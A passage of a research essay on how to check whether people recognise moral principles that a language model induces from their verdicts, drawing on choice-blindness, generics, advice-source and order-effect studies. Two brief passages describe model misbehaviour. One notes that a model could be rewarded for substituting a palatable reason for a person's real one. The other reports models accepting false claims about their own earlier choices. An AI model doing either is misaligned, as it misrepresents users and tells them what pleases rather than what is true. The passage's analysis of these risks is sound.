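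The table illustrates this. The last two rows assume that someone draws one from a pile of principles, half of them induced from her own verdicts and half from a stranger's.

| | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Accept their own principle | 85% | 60% |
| Accept a stranger's principle | 70% | 10% |
| *d′* | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Would pick their own out of a pair | 64% | 86% |
| Chance the principle is their own, after a yes | 55% | 86% |
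| Chance the principle is their own, after a no | 33% | 31% |

In the first study, a person's acceptance of a principle is barely more informative than chance. A rejection is more useful, because people who accept almost everything have probably noticed something wrong when they refuse. A designer whose users accept 85% of the principles they see might therefore learn more from the rejections.

Estimating these figures also takes more participants than one might expect. If 100 people judged their own principles and another 100 judged foils, the margin of error on the first study's *d′* would be about ±0.4, just small enough to rule out zero. With 20 people in each group, it would be about ±0.9, too large to distinguish a mediocre extracting model from a useless one.

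Two parts of the values-card trial come close to a foil comparison. The first comes from how Klingefjord and colleagues merged similar cards. Before showing a participant a new card, the software looked for an existing one that expressed the same value and, if it found one, showed her that instead. Some participants therefore judged a card that a model had written from someone else's interview. The 500 interviews ended up as 85 distinct cards. When the researchers checked these substitutions with participants, 95% felt that the merged card represented them well. The software chose merged cards for their similarity, so they aren't true foils, but the result shows that people can accept a card as their own even when it was written from someone else's words.

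In the other part, participants saw six cards, some from interviews about the question they had chosen and some from interviews about the other two. They selected the ones they thought would be wise to apply to their own question. Participants chose 38.2% of the cards written for their question and 38.3% of those written for a different one, so *d′* was zero. Klingefjord and colleagues had hoped for this, because they want values that carry over to new situations. But the result would be the same if the cards were too general to belong to any particular situation. The software had also picked cards close to the participant's own value, which made them harder to tell apart. Participants weren't accepting everything, since they left out more than 60% of the cards.

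Yun and colleagues did use real foils, though for answers and not for principles. Participants read four unlabelled replies to the same question, for example about what the wealthy owe to society, and rated each from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"). A language model had written one reply from the participant's chats, one from their survey scores, one from a randomly generated set of values, and one as someone with opposite values. From the published means and standard deviations, one can work out how far apart the ratings were in standard deviations, which is roughly comparable to *d′*:

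| Question | Chat-based reply against random | Survey-based reply against random | Chat-based reply against opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wealth and responsibility | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Community or individual freedom | 1.3 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| Participants' own questions | 0.8 | 0.7 | 2.0 |

People could tell replies based on their own values from replies based on random ones, with a gap of around one standard deviation. The middle column is the most useful. The model that wrote the chat-based reply had seen how the participant writes, and participants rated style as well as content, so some of that reply's advantage may come from its wording. The survey-based reply was based only on 19 numbers, so its advantage over random values suggests that people recognised the values themselves. Because participants had supplied those numbers, this is evidence that people can recognise their own self-description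 in another form, but not that a model can infer their values.

Even the random replies averaged between 3.4 and 3.7 out of 6, close to the midpoint. Participants found them agreeable and general enough to cover almost any view. One participant gave the top rating to both the reply based on his chats and the one from his supposed opposite, explaining that they didn't contradict each other.

The last column also shows how much the size of the lead depends on the foil. On the participants' own questions, the chat-based reply is 0.8 standard deviations ahead of random values and 2.0 ahead of opposite ones. A researcher can therefore get an impressive figure by choosing a foil that nobody would accept.

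A stranger's principle is a fairer comparison, but only if the stranger judged the same cases. Otherwise Ana could recognize hers just because it mentions lying and the stranger's is about animals. Even then, if she and the stranger agree about the cases, the model may induce nearly the same principle for both. Ana would be right to accept both, and *d′* would be low because the two share a moral outlook, even if the model had described them perfectly. Researchers would do better to pair people whose verdicts differ and to report how much they differ.

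Principle C is a much harder foil. It fits Ana's four verdicts as well as S does, so she may well accept both. A study that uses only strangers' principles as foils could report a *d′* of 1.5 without showing whether she holds S or C, because both might be easy to tell from a stranger's principle.

### Stating the reason first and applying it elsewhere

In a dispute about moral dumbfounding, some psychologists required more than acceptance. People are morally dumbfounded when they are sure that an act is wrong but can't give a reason. Over and Greenberg's study included a typical case, in which a car kills someone's dog and the owner, having heard that dog meat is delicious, cooks and eats it. Around a quarter of participants gave this the highest rating for immorality, and 8% gave it the lowest. Many people who object strongly to such a case struggle to explain why.

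Sceptics proposed that dumbfounded people do have reasons, and may believe that the act could cause harm or that breaking a moral norm is wrong in itself. In a 2015 study, Edward Royzman and colleagues excluded participants who endorsed these reasons, and dumbfounding seemed to fall to a statistically insignificant level.

*Reasons or rationalizations: The role of principles in the moral dumbfounding paradigm* (2020) argues that endorsing a reason does not show that someone judged on that basis. It requires that people can also articulate the reason themselves and apply it consistently in other situations. In the first of its three studies, participants read a moral scenario and immediately explained their judgment in their own words. The researchers then excluded only people who had both mentioned a reason and endorsed it, and evidence of dumbfounding reappeared. The other two studies added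 three questions about whether people applied the harm-based reason across different contexts. Few participants articulated the reason, endorsed it and applied it consistently.

To apply this standard to Ana, a designer would ask her to explain her verdicts before she sees S, then ask whether she accepts S, and then give her new cases. Suppose she says that the lie to her relative was fine because "it would have terrified her", accepts S, and goes on to excuse lies that prevent suffering in the new cases. That is much better evidence for S than her acceptance alone. At least one new case has to be a diagnostic one, like the patient who wants the truth, because if they all resemble the friend and the customer, C will pass the consistency test as easily as S.

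The demand for consistency can also be too strict. Someone may think eating the dog is wrong because it risks illness and still see nothing wrong with raw oysters. She may not have meant the reason she gave, or she may have meant it with an exception she hasn't put into words, such as for risks people take knowingly. An inconsistent answer is a good reason to ask her another question, but it doesn't show that the reason played no part in her judgment.

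Requiring people to articulate the reason for their judgments is harder to reconcile with the purpose of the loop. The requirement makes sense in a dispute about whether people have such reasons, but the loop is for people who can judge cases without being able to state a rule. If Ana can't explain her verdicts, S may still describe them correctly, so her failure to explain them should count as weaker evidence than an explanation would. It is still worth asking her an open question about her reasons, but this has to happen before she reads S, because afterwards she will be able to state S whether or not it had anything to do with her verdicts.

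## Accepting a principle because it is presented as one's own

When Ana reads "Your answers suggest that you think lying is acceptable when it prevents serious suffering", she reads a claim about lying and a claim about herself. She might accept the principle because it seems right, or because a machine has told her that she already thinks it. To isolate the effect of being told what one thinks, psychologists have secretly swapped a person's answer for a different one and asked her to explain it. Many people don't object, and they give reasons for the swapped answer.

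Psychologists call this choice blindness. In the first such experiment, published in 2005, people chose the more attractive of two faces and were sometimes shown the other face as if they had chosen it. They objected to only 13% of these swaps at the time. Most people care little about strangers' faces, so the result left open whether the same would happen with moral opinions.

### A survey that reversed its own statements

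Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tested this with 160 people walking through a park in Sweden. Each person got a clipboard with a two-page questionnaire and rated 12 statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). For 81 of them, the statements were general principles, for example that a society should put its citizens' welfare before their personal integrity. The other 79 rated statements that applied such principles to current issues, for example whether governments should be allowed to monitor email to fight crime and terrorism.

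The researchers had lightly glued a slip of paper with the original statements over part of the first page. When a participant folded that page behind the clipboard, the slip stuck to stronger glue and came off. When she turned back to the page, her ratings were unchanged, but some of the statements now meant the opposite. Someone who had given an 8 to a statement forbidding surveillance now saw that 8 next to a statement permitting it.

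The experimenter then asked the participant to read three statements aloud, two of them reversed, and explain her ratings. The experimenter also restated each view as a question ("so you do agree that...?") to prevent misunderstandings. Hall and colleagues counted a reversal as corrected if the participant noticed something wrong at the time, or said in the debriefing that she had felt something was wrong and could point to the statement. They left out 36 reversals where the rating was exactly in the middle, since reversing a neutral rating changes nothing, and 13 where the trick failed.

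| | General principles | Current issues |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed at the time | 33.8% | 48.6% |
| Reported only in the debriefing | 10.6% | 1.4% |
| Corrected in total | 44.4% | 50.0% |

The published figures aren't entirely consistent. The text gives 8% where the table has 10.6%, and the table's overall total is larger than the sum of its parts. On any of these figures, people accepted about half of the reversals. Each person faced two, so the share who accepted at least one was higher, at 69%.

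Many of these people also argued for the reversed view. Three raters who did not know the original ratings judged from transcripts of the explanations where each speaker stood on the scale. For changed statements, their estimates matched the reversed rating (correlation 0.71) at least as well as they matched the real rating for unchanged statements (0.59). For 53% of participants, all three raters agreed that the person had argued for the opposite of their original view at least once. Almost nobody suspected a trick, and those who objected thought they had misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale.

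Participants who described their moral opinions as strong in general were no better at noticing the reversals. People did catch more reversals of statements they had rated near either end of the scale, but they still let 31% of the reversals stand when they had given a 1 or a 9.

Hall and colleagues had expected general principles to be easier to reverse, because an abstract statement leaves more room for exceptions. The table shows such a gap at the time of reading, but it came from the politically active participants, who noticed more reversals in the issues version than their counterparts did in the principles version. After the researchers allowed for this, the two versions did not differ. General wording therefore made little difference to most people, but those most involved in public debates seem to have had an advantage only when the statements were specific, whereas induced principles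 are general.

### Why people let it stand

The participants probably had real opinions, because even the undetected reversals moved their positions by an average of 4.4 points on the nine-point scale. Hall and colleagues also find it implausible that half the Swedish population has no view on the most prominent moral issues of the day. But they couldn't say whether people with strong ratings are less likely to accept a reversal, because reversing an extreme rating also moves it further, which might make the change easier to spot.

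In *Correction of Manipulated Responses in the Choice Blindness Paradigm*, Strandberg, Hall and colleagues (2019) had 118 people mark their views on political issues on a tablet, which later moved some of the marks to a random point on the opposite side of the scale. Participants corrected 58.4% of these changes. They were much more likely to correct a change when their original rating was strong, so weak opinions explain part of choice blindness. The distance the mark had moved past the middle had a small and uncertain effect. How important people said an issue was to them, or how confident they said they felt about it, did not reliably predict corrections, although the data don't rule out a modest effect of confidence. A designer may therefore learn less from asking Ana how sure she is of a principle than from asking how strongly she agrees with it.

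Forgetting could also play a part, and Hall and colleagues didn't test their participants' memory. But it explains too little, because a woman who has forgotten her rating but still opposes surveillance should disagree when she reads that it ought to be permitted. *Is the Emotional Dog Blind to Its Choices?* reports a test of whether such a fresh reaction helps people reject a false answer. Participants judged whether various acts were wrong, then reread some of the descriptions and saw the opposite answer presented as theirs. Half saw it while rereading and half only afterwards. The researchers expected people who could react to the story first to reject the false answer more often, but the groups did not differ. This experiment is the closest of these to Ana's task because its participants judged particular acts.

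The most serious criticism is that people notice the swap and keep quiet. Hall and colleagues had tried to prevent this by telling participants that there was no time limit and that nobody would judge their opinions. They also reasoned that everyone finds it easy to admit to ticking the wrong box, and participants seemed surprised in the debriefing. But Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, found in an experiment with photographs that people often noticed swaps without saying so. Forty-one people repeatedly chose the more beautiful of two pictures, and eight times the computer showed them the one they had rejected. They objected to 56% of these swaps. Afterwards, when they looked through all the pairs, they correctly picked out 84% of the swapped ones, with few false alarms, including about five in six of the swaps they had not objected to.

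Of the ten participants who had never objected, nine said they had thought the swaps were part of the experiment, and eight said they had given reasons for the picture on the screen anyway. Participants' pupils also widened, a common sign of surprise, after swaps they didn't mention until later. Grassi and colleagues claim that this happened whether or not people ever reported the swap. But their data for swaps that participants never reported are weaker, with only 16 usable trials from 11 people and no statistically significant effect, so some participants may have missed some of them.

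It's unclear how far this criticism applies to the survey in the park, because a computer can plausibly show the wrong picture, but the writing on a sheet of paper in someone's hands doesn't normally change. Hall and colleagues' debriefing found few extra detections, although they didn't ask participants to pick the altered statements from a complete list, as Grassi and colleagues did with the pictures. Some people who accepted a reversal had probably noticed it, which would make the true rate of blindness lower than the published one. Strandberg and colleagues provide a little evidence against politeness as the main cause. A week before the experiment, they measured how much each person cared about being consistent, a trait other researchers have linked to giving in to social pressure. This trait did not predict who would correct the false marks.

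People may also trust the record. Grassi and colleagues argue that a convincing magic trick gives people a good reason to believe that the altered answer is their own, because the alternative is to doubt how the physical world works. The corrections in the tablet experiment support this. When participants explained why they wanted to change a mark, they blamed their own misunderstanding in 37% of the explanations, blamed the equipment in 34%, and said they had changed their minds in 29%. Those who said they had changed their minds believed the false record of their answer but still rejected the view. So telling people "this is what you said" can convince them that they gave an answer without convincing them that it is right.

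The remaining explanation is that people construct their reasons on the spot. This fits the transcripts, but it doesn't explain why people accepted the reversed statement. Hall and colleagues see some support for the theory that moral judgments begin as gut feelings and that people find reasons later, but they also see a problem for it, because the reversed statement should have felt wrong. Once someone starts arguing for a view, she may persuade herself. The psychologist Liane Young told Corbyn, in *People Can Be Tricked into Reversing Their Opinions on Morality*, that someone who has been fooled into thinking she holds a view will "do the work" of finding reasons for it. *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) reports that the resulting changes can last.

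### Later experiments

Other researchers have reproduced the effect, though how often people object depends heavily on the set-up. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* reports a computerised version of the experiment with faces in Singapore, where participants objected to 16.9% of the swaps, close to the original 13%. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, used the kind of task that produces training data for chatbots. Fifty people compared pairs of AI answers and explained their choices, and four times each, the page swapped in the answer they had rejected. They failed to report 91% of the swaps. One participant chose an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the other answer, which states that Lucifer is a planet, as "specific and accurate". Wu also found signs that people noticed some swaps without reporting them.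 Some explanations described the original choice, and 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps.

Much of the evidence on moral, political and religious opinions comes from the Lund group that ran the 2012 survey. *I once was blind* (McKay, Hall and colleagues, 2025), which members of the group worked on, reports three studies of religious beliefs, such as whether there is life after death. Many participants endorsed and justified the reverse of what they had said, and religious people were no less likely than atheists to notice the reversal. In 2012, the psychologist Tania Lombrozo told Corbyn that she would like to see more diverse participants and claims closer to everyday life, such as whether it is wrong to eat meat. Ana's cases of promises and lies would fit that request well.

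### From a false record to a true one

Showing Ana a principle doesn't require falsifying anything. Her four verdicts are real, so if S misrepresents her, the mistake lies in the inference from them to S. The mistake is also likely to be smaller than in the park, where people accepted the opposite of their own view. S is consistent with everything Ana has said and may misrepresent her only on cases like the patient who asks for the truth.

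Such a mistake is harder to catch, however. A participant who rated a statement could remember her rating, or could still hold the view behind it. Ana never rated S, so she can only ask herself what she thinks of it now. The tablet experiment suggests that people resist false attributions best when they have strong opinions about the statement. Ana has firm opinions about the cases involving a friend, a relative, a customer and a colleague, but she may have none about what excuses lying in general.

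Olson and Cyr's experiment in *Emulating Future Neurotechnology Using Magic* (2022) is closer to Ana's situation in this respect. They led 59 people to believe that a sham brain scanner could read their deep-seated attitudes, then told them at random that their brains had a positive or a negative attitude towards charity. The participants had not stated that attitude themselves, so they couldn't compare the feedback with an earlier answer. Around 80% of them came up with explanations for the feedback, and their attitudes moved in the direction the machine had indicated, but their donations did not. The 80% isn't comparable with the acceptance rates in the park, because someone can explain a surprising result without fully believing it. It does suggest that people will find reasons for a view they never expressed if they trust the source, so Ana should explain her verdicts before she reads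 S.

Unlike the people with the sham scanner, Ana can check the basis of the claim if the interface lists her verdicts next to the principle and marks which ones it fits. If the extracting model had written "you may lie to spare someone embarrassment", she could see that the customer's case contradicts it and reject it without consulting any general opinion. She could also see that S has little support, because only two of the four cases involve lying and neither is about a person who has asked for the truth.

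The list would not help her choose between S and C, because both fit it. It might even make her more confident in S, since matching all four of her verdicts looks like proof. In the park, the sheet persuaded participants because it had their own ratings on it, so showing someone her own answers can make her more likely to trust whatever is presented with them.

None of the experiments with people described here compared a principle shown alone with one shown beside the verdicts behind it. Wu ran the closest test, but on fifteen language models rather than people. Each model chose between two answers, and then the experimenter calmly told it that it had preferred the other one. When the model's original choice and reasoning were still in the conversation, nine of the fifteen models accepted the false claim at most 1.5% of the time. When the conversation contained only the choice, four models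 accepted the claim significantly more often, including DeepSeek-R1, which went from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models did well either way, and one showed the opposite pattern. If people are at all similar, a list that included Ana's reasons ("she told us she didn't want to know") as well as her verdicts would protect her better.

Even with a full record, the typical model gave in more than 90% of the time when the experimenter described its choice correctly but said that the other answer was much better.

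An experiment with people would have to include some principles that conflict with one of the person's verdicts. If seeing the list of verdicts helps people check the principles, they should reject more of the conflicting ones and go on accepting those that fit. If the list mainly makes the principles seem more authoritative, they will accept more of both kinds.

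## Wording, source and order of cases

Once Ana's four verdicts are settled and the extracting model has chosen S, the designer of the loop still has to decide how to present S to her. The designer could word S bluntly or with hedges, frame it as a description of how she judges cases or as a proposed rule for everyone, and label it with its author. The designer or the model also chose the cases she judged and their order. None of these choices makes S any more or less her principle, but some affect what people accept.

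### Sentences that survive exceptions

Most people will agree that "ducks lay eggs" is true, although male ducks don't lay eggs. Linguists call such sentences generics. A generic describes a kind without specifying how many of its members the description applies to, and it can be true despite exceptions. "Snakes are venomous" is true even though only 15% of snake species are.

Lerner and Leslie (2013), in *Generics, Generalism, and Reflective Equilibrium*, point out that many moral principles are generics, such as "lying is wrong". Someone can believe that lying is wrong and also that Germans who hid Jews did nothing wrong when they lied to the Nazis. She can't consistently hold that second belief and also believe that lying is always wrong, because a single permissible lie would make the universal statement false.

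Psychologists have found that people often accept a false universal, such as "all ducks lay eggs", when the corresponding generic, "ducks lay eggs", is true. One explanation is that loose generalisation comes naturally and early in life, while checking a claim about "all" takes effort, so people judge the generic instead. Lerner and Leslie argue that the same happens in ethics, where a universal principle may seem compelling only because the corresponding generic is true. In that case, its appeal is poor evidence that it holds without exception.

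In one experiment, four-year-olds saw pictures of eight invented animals called gorps, six of which had curly hair. Each child first pointed to every gorp, to show that she knew all eight were gorps. When the researchers then asked whether all gorps have curly hair, the children said yes 51% of the time, even though the two exceptions were in front of them. When the question was about "all of these gorps", they said yes 21% of the time. Adults didn't make the mistake with gorps, but Lerner and Leslie think that they still make it when a task is more demanding. Ana's task might be demanding enough, because she would have to think of the exceptions to S herself.

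Here are four ways of writing the part of S that concerns lying, with what each implies about the comforting lie to the patient who has asked for the truth:

| Form | Wording | Implied verdict on the patient | Answer from Ana that would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | Lying to prevent serious suffering is acceptable | None | None |
| Hedged | Other things being equal, you may lie to prevent serious suffering | None | None |
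| Universal | You may always lie to prevent serious suffering | Permissible | Wrong |
| Universal with a stated exception | You may always lie to prevent serious suffering, but never to someone who has asked for the truth | Wrong | Permissible |

The generic and hedged versions are easy to accept because they commit Ana to little. They also make it harder to tell principles apart. If S and C are both generics, neither settles the patient's case, so Ana could accept both whatever she says about him. A stranger's principle would probably be easier to accept in this form too, so the acceptance rate could rise without people getting better at telling their own principles from a stranger's.

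Extraction software is likely to produce generics, because the ten-word limit in the standard prompt leaves little room for exceptions. But the model that tests a rule on a case treats the rule as if it settled the case. The software may therefore score S as a universal while Ana accepts it only as a generic, so her agreement doesn't cover the patient.

Designers can still use generics. If Ana thinks that lying to prevent suffering is acceptable, with exceptions she can't list, the generic is the most accurate statement of her view. The designer could ask Ana about both forms. If she accepts the generic but rejects the universal, her view has exceptions, and the next question should be about what they are.

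### Supporting an act and rejecting the rule

People can also be less willing to accept a principle when it is stated generally. In *Should you save the more useful?*, Caviola, Schubert and Mogensen (2021) ran eight experiments, mostly about whether to rescue the person who contributes more to society, with 2,310 people in total. In the first, some participants imagined that a volcano had erupted on an island and that they had time to save only one person, either Allen, a doctor who specialised in a form of heart surgery that very few people can perform, or Bob, who had been unemployed for years. Other participants read about a government policy that, in such evacuations, gave priority to people who contribute more to society, with a doctor and an unemployed person as the example.

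Agreement with saving Allen averaged 5.28 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Agreement with the policy averaged 3.80, just below the neutral midpoint. The gap is 0.93 standard deviations, so a randomly chosen person asked about Allen would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen person asked about the policy roughly three times in four.

That experiment can't show that generality caused the gap. One group said what they would do themselves, while the other judged a government policy, and Allen and Bob had names while the people covered by the policy did not. "I would prioritise saving Allen" also leaves room for trying to save Bob afterwards. Caviola and colleagues removed these differences in later experiments, and the gap remained, even when the rule covered only cases exactly like the single decision. Anyone who supported the act and opposed the rule was then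 treating identical situations differently. The gap also appeared in dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save others.

Such a person isn't necessarily confused. Caviola and colleagues suggest that people may worry about the harmful effects of having a rule, or may be averse to such trade-offs unless a decision is unavoidable. Ana could think she was right to lie to her dying relative and still not want a hospital to adopt S for its staff, because patients would then never know when to believe a doctor. If she reads S as a proposed rule, she may reject it even though it describes exactly how she judges cases.

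A person may agree too readily with a generally worded principle if she hears it as a rough description, and not readily enough if she hears it as a policy. "You may lie to prevent serious suffering" can be heard either way. A designer can separate the two readings by asking her whether the principle describes how she judges, and then whether she would want people to follow it.

The gap should be smaller for Ana than in the volcano experiment, where different people judged the act and the policy. The difference shrank significantly when the same people evaluated both together. Ana judges her cases before reading the principle, and an interface that lists her verdicts next to S would bring the two even closer together.

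### The name on the advice

Ana knows that software wrote S, which might make her cautious. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) tested how much the source of moral advice matters. In May 2023, they asked Americans whether it would be right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley that would otherwise kill five people. Before answering, each participant read a short exchange in which someone asked a general question, such as whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five, and got a clear answer.

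Krügel and colleagues varied whether the advice was for or against the sacrifice, whether it came with an argument, and whether it was attributed to ChatGPT or to "a moral advisor". ChatGPT had written all of the advice. The analysis covers the 1,269 people who could afterwards identify both the adviser and the advice. The table gives the share who thought it right to push the stranger.

| Label and form of the advice | Advised to push | Advised not to push | Difference |
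|---|---|---|---|
| Moral advisor, with argument | 75% | 18% | 57 points |
| Moral advisor, without argument | 78% | 19% | 59 points |
| ChatGPT, with argument | 70% | 27% | 43 points |
| ChatGPT, without argument | 77% | 23% | 54 points |

People followed the advice in every row. The effect looks somewhat smaller for ChatGPT, but neither column varies more than chance would explain. People still followed the advice when told that a chatbot wrote it, and giving reasons didn't make it more effective.

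Some of these numbers may be larger than they would be in other cases, because Krügel and colleagues chose the bridge case after an earlier study of theirs found that advice had a surprisingly strong influence on it. Nobody answered without advice, so the experiment can't show how much either recommendation changed people's answers. The check on who remembered the advice may also have removed more people from one side than the other, since 681 of those who passed had read advice to push and 588 had read advice against it. If the researchers assigned people evenly, that imbalance is unlikely to be chance, but it also seems unlikely to explain gaps of 43 points or more.

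Participants also rated, from 0 to 6, how plausible the advice was and how much moral authority the adviser had. Among those who followed the advice, people advised by ChatGPT rated their adviser's authority lower than people advised by the moral advisor did (2.79 against 3.19 with an argument), but found the same advice more plausible (4.31 against 3.79). Krügel and colleagues think that people wanted a way out of a painful dilemma, followed the advice because it offered one, and justified this to themselves afterwards. On their account, people advised by ChatGPT credited its reasoning because they couldn't appeal to its authority.

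That explanation is possible, but the comparison includes only people who followed the advice. Random assignment doesn't make those two groups alike, because the people who followed ChatGPT's advice may have been those who found it especially convincing. The gap in plausibility is also much smaller among all participants, at 3.95 against 3.76. A simpler explanation for the remaining gap may be that people expected less of a chatbot in 2023 and were impressed when it made sense.

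The effect of adding arguments is stronger evidence for the researchers' view. People rated advice with an argument about 0.65 points more plausible than advice without one, under both labels, but were no more likely to follow it. Ana's rating of how plausible S sounds may therefore be a poor guide to whether she will act on it. The rating could also rise if the software added a paragraph of reasons for S, without any change in what she accepts.

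Ana's situation differs from the participants' in two ways. They had not judged any cases beforehand, whereas she has four firm verdicts to check S against. She is also reading a claim about what she thinks rather than advice about what to do, and the experiments with altered questionnaires suggest that such a claim can itself influence people. A closer test would show people the same induced principle with different labels after they had given their verdicts.

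### Which case came first

Suppose a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people. In the Switch case, someone can flip a switch to divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead. In the Push case, the only way to stop it is to push a heavy man in front of it. Many people think it is fine to flip the switch, and most think it is wrong to push the man.

The doctrine of double effect is the traditional justification for treating the two cases differently. It holds that harming someone as a means to a good end is worse than causing the same harm as a foreseen side effect. The heavy man's death is the means of saving the five, because his body stops the boxcar. The person on the side track dies as a side effect, since the diversion would have saved the five even if the side track had been empty.

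Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave pairs of cases like these to professional philosophers and others, and varied which case came first. People who read Push first condemned it and then, apparently to be consistent, judged Switch almost as harshly. People who read Switch first approved of it and still condemned Push. Schwitzgebel (2011) reports in *The Instability of Philosophers' Judgments about Hypothetical Moral Scenarios* that 54% of philosophers rated the cases as morally equal in one order and 73% in the other, and that the shift was about as large for non-philosophers. According to Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2021), other researchers have since confirmed order effects on philosophers' verdicts.

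At the end, Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked everyone whether using one person's death as a means of saving several is better than, worse than or the same as causing it as a side effect. Those who answered "worse" counted as endorsing the doctrine. *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (Schwitzgebel 2012) gives the results for philosophers. In a second experiment, reported in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with other graduate degrees. The table shows how many endorsed the doctrine.

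| Group | Order that favours judging the cases differently | Order that favours judging them alike |
|---|---|---|
| Philosophers, 2012 | 62% | 46% |
| Philosophers, 2012, two pairs of cases ordered the same way | 70% | 28% |
| Ethics PhDs, 2012, two pairs of cases ordered the same way | 62% | 29% |
| Philosophers, 2015 | 59% | 62% |
| Non-philosophers, 2015 | 51% | 58% |

The second pair of cases in the 2012 study concerned moral luck, such as one drunk driver who hits a tree and another who hits a girl. When both pairs were ordered to push answers the same way, support for a principle that philosophers have debated for decades ranged from a minority to a large majority, depending on the order. Everyone had read all the cases before judging the principle.

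The 2015 experiment did not reproduce this. Philosophers' support for the doctrine hardly depended on the order. The margin of error runs from 12 points lower to 6 points higher with Switch first, which excludes the 16-point rise of 2012. But the 2015 experiment differed from the first by leaving out moral luck, adding problems about diseases and nuclear accidents, and telling half the participants to reflect. Only 66 philosophers saw something close to the original and hadn't heard of the earlier research. Their support was almost the same in both orders, but with so few people the true difference could be more than 20 points either way.

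Non-philosophers' answers are harder still to interpret. In 2012, their answers about double effect did not follow the expected pattern, and Schwitzgebel suspects that many didn't see how the abstract question related to cases they had read much earlier. But the order of cases about doing and allowing harm did affect their view of the corresponding principle, though it didn't affect philosophers' view. In 2015, the order affected non-philosophers' support for double effect in the opposite direction from the one predicted, and Schwitzgebel and Cushman say they have no explanation. So the order of cases reliably changes verdicts, but it's uncertain when it also changes support for the principle.

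Jeremy Pierce, commenting on Schwitzgebel's post, objected that some philosophers think ethics should proceed by choosing a principle to fit one's verdicts. The loop also works this way, and a principle that didn't depend on Ana's verdicts would be useless. Schwitzgebel replied that people can arrive at a true principle this way. His complaint is that the philosophers' verdicts shifted for reasons they would not have accepted, and they then used the principle to justify those verdicts. An interface that lists Ana's verdicts next to S can't show this, because S would fit the shifted verdicts perfectly.

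The order of the cases could change Ana's judgments before any principle is extracted from them. *Order effects in moral judgment* (2012) describes a pattern in earlier research, in which order affects people's judgment of an act only if they normally find it acceptable, and only right after a case where they found the act unacceptable. If the lie to the customer came just before the lie to the dying relative, Ana might judge the second lie more harshly. If she called it wrong, neither S nor C would fit, and the extracting model might write "You may break promises in an emergency, but never lie."

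It is unclear whether ordinary lies and promises produce such effects. *Sacrificing objects instead of persons* (2025) reports that the effects disappear, or occur in both directions, when the cases involve destroying objects instead of people. But the same paper finds order effects on judgments of whether an act breaks a rule, the kind of judgment Ana makes when she checks S against a new case.

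### Which cases were in the set

In the 2015 study, half the participants saw a variant of Push called Drop, in which someone pulls a lever to drop the victim through a trapdoor in front of the boxcar. The doctrine of double effect doesn't distinguish the two cases, since the victim's death is the means in both and they differ only in physical contact. Even so, 60% of non-philosophers endorsed the doctrine after seeing Push and 50% after seeing Drop. For philosophers, the figures were 63% and 57%, a difference that could be due to chance.

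This is probably because physical contact makes Push seem worse, and people then accept a respectable principle that accounts for the contrast with Switch. Cushman and Greene's *The Philosopher in the Theater* (2011) describes evidence that physical force affects people's judgments but that many reject it as morally irrelevant once they notice its role. One participant reported being fooled because the less direct method seemed more passive. The principle "pushing is worse than pulling a lever" may describe people's judgments more accurately than double effect does, but few people would endorse it, and double effect is easier to accept.

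A model that writes principles for people to approve would be rewarded for replacing the real reason for a judgment with one they would accept. If Ana had judged the lie to the customer more harshly because she imagined telling it to someone's face, the model might do better to attribute her judgment to a concern for honesty in business, because she would probably agree with that explanation.

The choice of cases also affected philosophers' answers, but on another question. After seeing Drop, 32% of them said that harming one person face to face to help several others is morally better than doing so impersonally, compared with 22% after seeing Push. Non-philosophers showed no detectable difference. The two shifts, each about ten points, appeared in different groups and for different principles, so they could be partly due to chance. Neither depends on the order of the cases, so shuffling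 the cases would not remove them.

### What the designer can hold constant

A model that runs the whole loop chooses the cases, their order, the wording of the principle and what to say about its source. It can bias all of these in the same direction without anyone intending it. If it concludes from Ana's first verdict that her concern is suffering, it might keep asking her about suffering and then present S as a generic. She would have thought about suffering in every case, and S would be almost impossible to refute.

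Different controls deal with different parts of this:

| What the designer varies or fixes | What it deals with | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Generic and universal wordings of the same principle | Assent to a loose statement that looks like assent to a strict one | Exceptions that the person hasn't thought of |
| Separate questions about description and rule | Rejection of an accurate principle because it would make a bad policy | Reluctance to admit to an unflattering principle |
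| A random source label, or none | Differences between labels in how readily people accept | The influence of advice as such, which Krügel and colleagues found under both labels |
| Random order of cases | A tilt in the average results for many users | The effect on each user of the one order she saw |
| Several sets of cases, or several descriptions of each case | Dependence on vivid details that the principle doesn't mention | Features that every set has in common |

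Random order helps Ana herself the least. If the software shuffles the cases for every user, order effects will mostly cancel out in the overall acceptance rate, but her own verdicts still come from a single sequence. Slowing her down is unlikely to help either. In 2015, Schwitzgebel and Cushman made half their participants wait before answering and asked them to consider variants of each case. These participants took about twice as long, but the order effects on their verdicts were no smaller. The effects were also no smaller among philosophers who said they already had stable opinions on the subject, so Ana's firmness about her answers may not help.

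When a reader asked what would happen if philosophers learned about order effects and could reconsider, Schwitzgebel said this might reduce the effect, but might also strengthen it by making them more anxious to be consistent. A simpler approach than warning people is to give Ana the same cases in another order a few weeks later and induce principles only from the verdicts that stay the same.

The choice of cases is harder to control, because the loop needs a model that chooses well. To separate S from C, someone has to keep both principles in mind and pick a case like the patient, which a random set might never include. As a reasonable compromise, the model could propose the diagnostic cases, and the software could mix them with others, shuffle them and present them before Ana has seen any principle.

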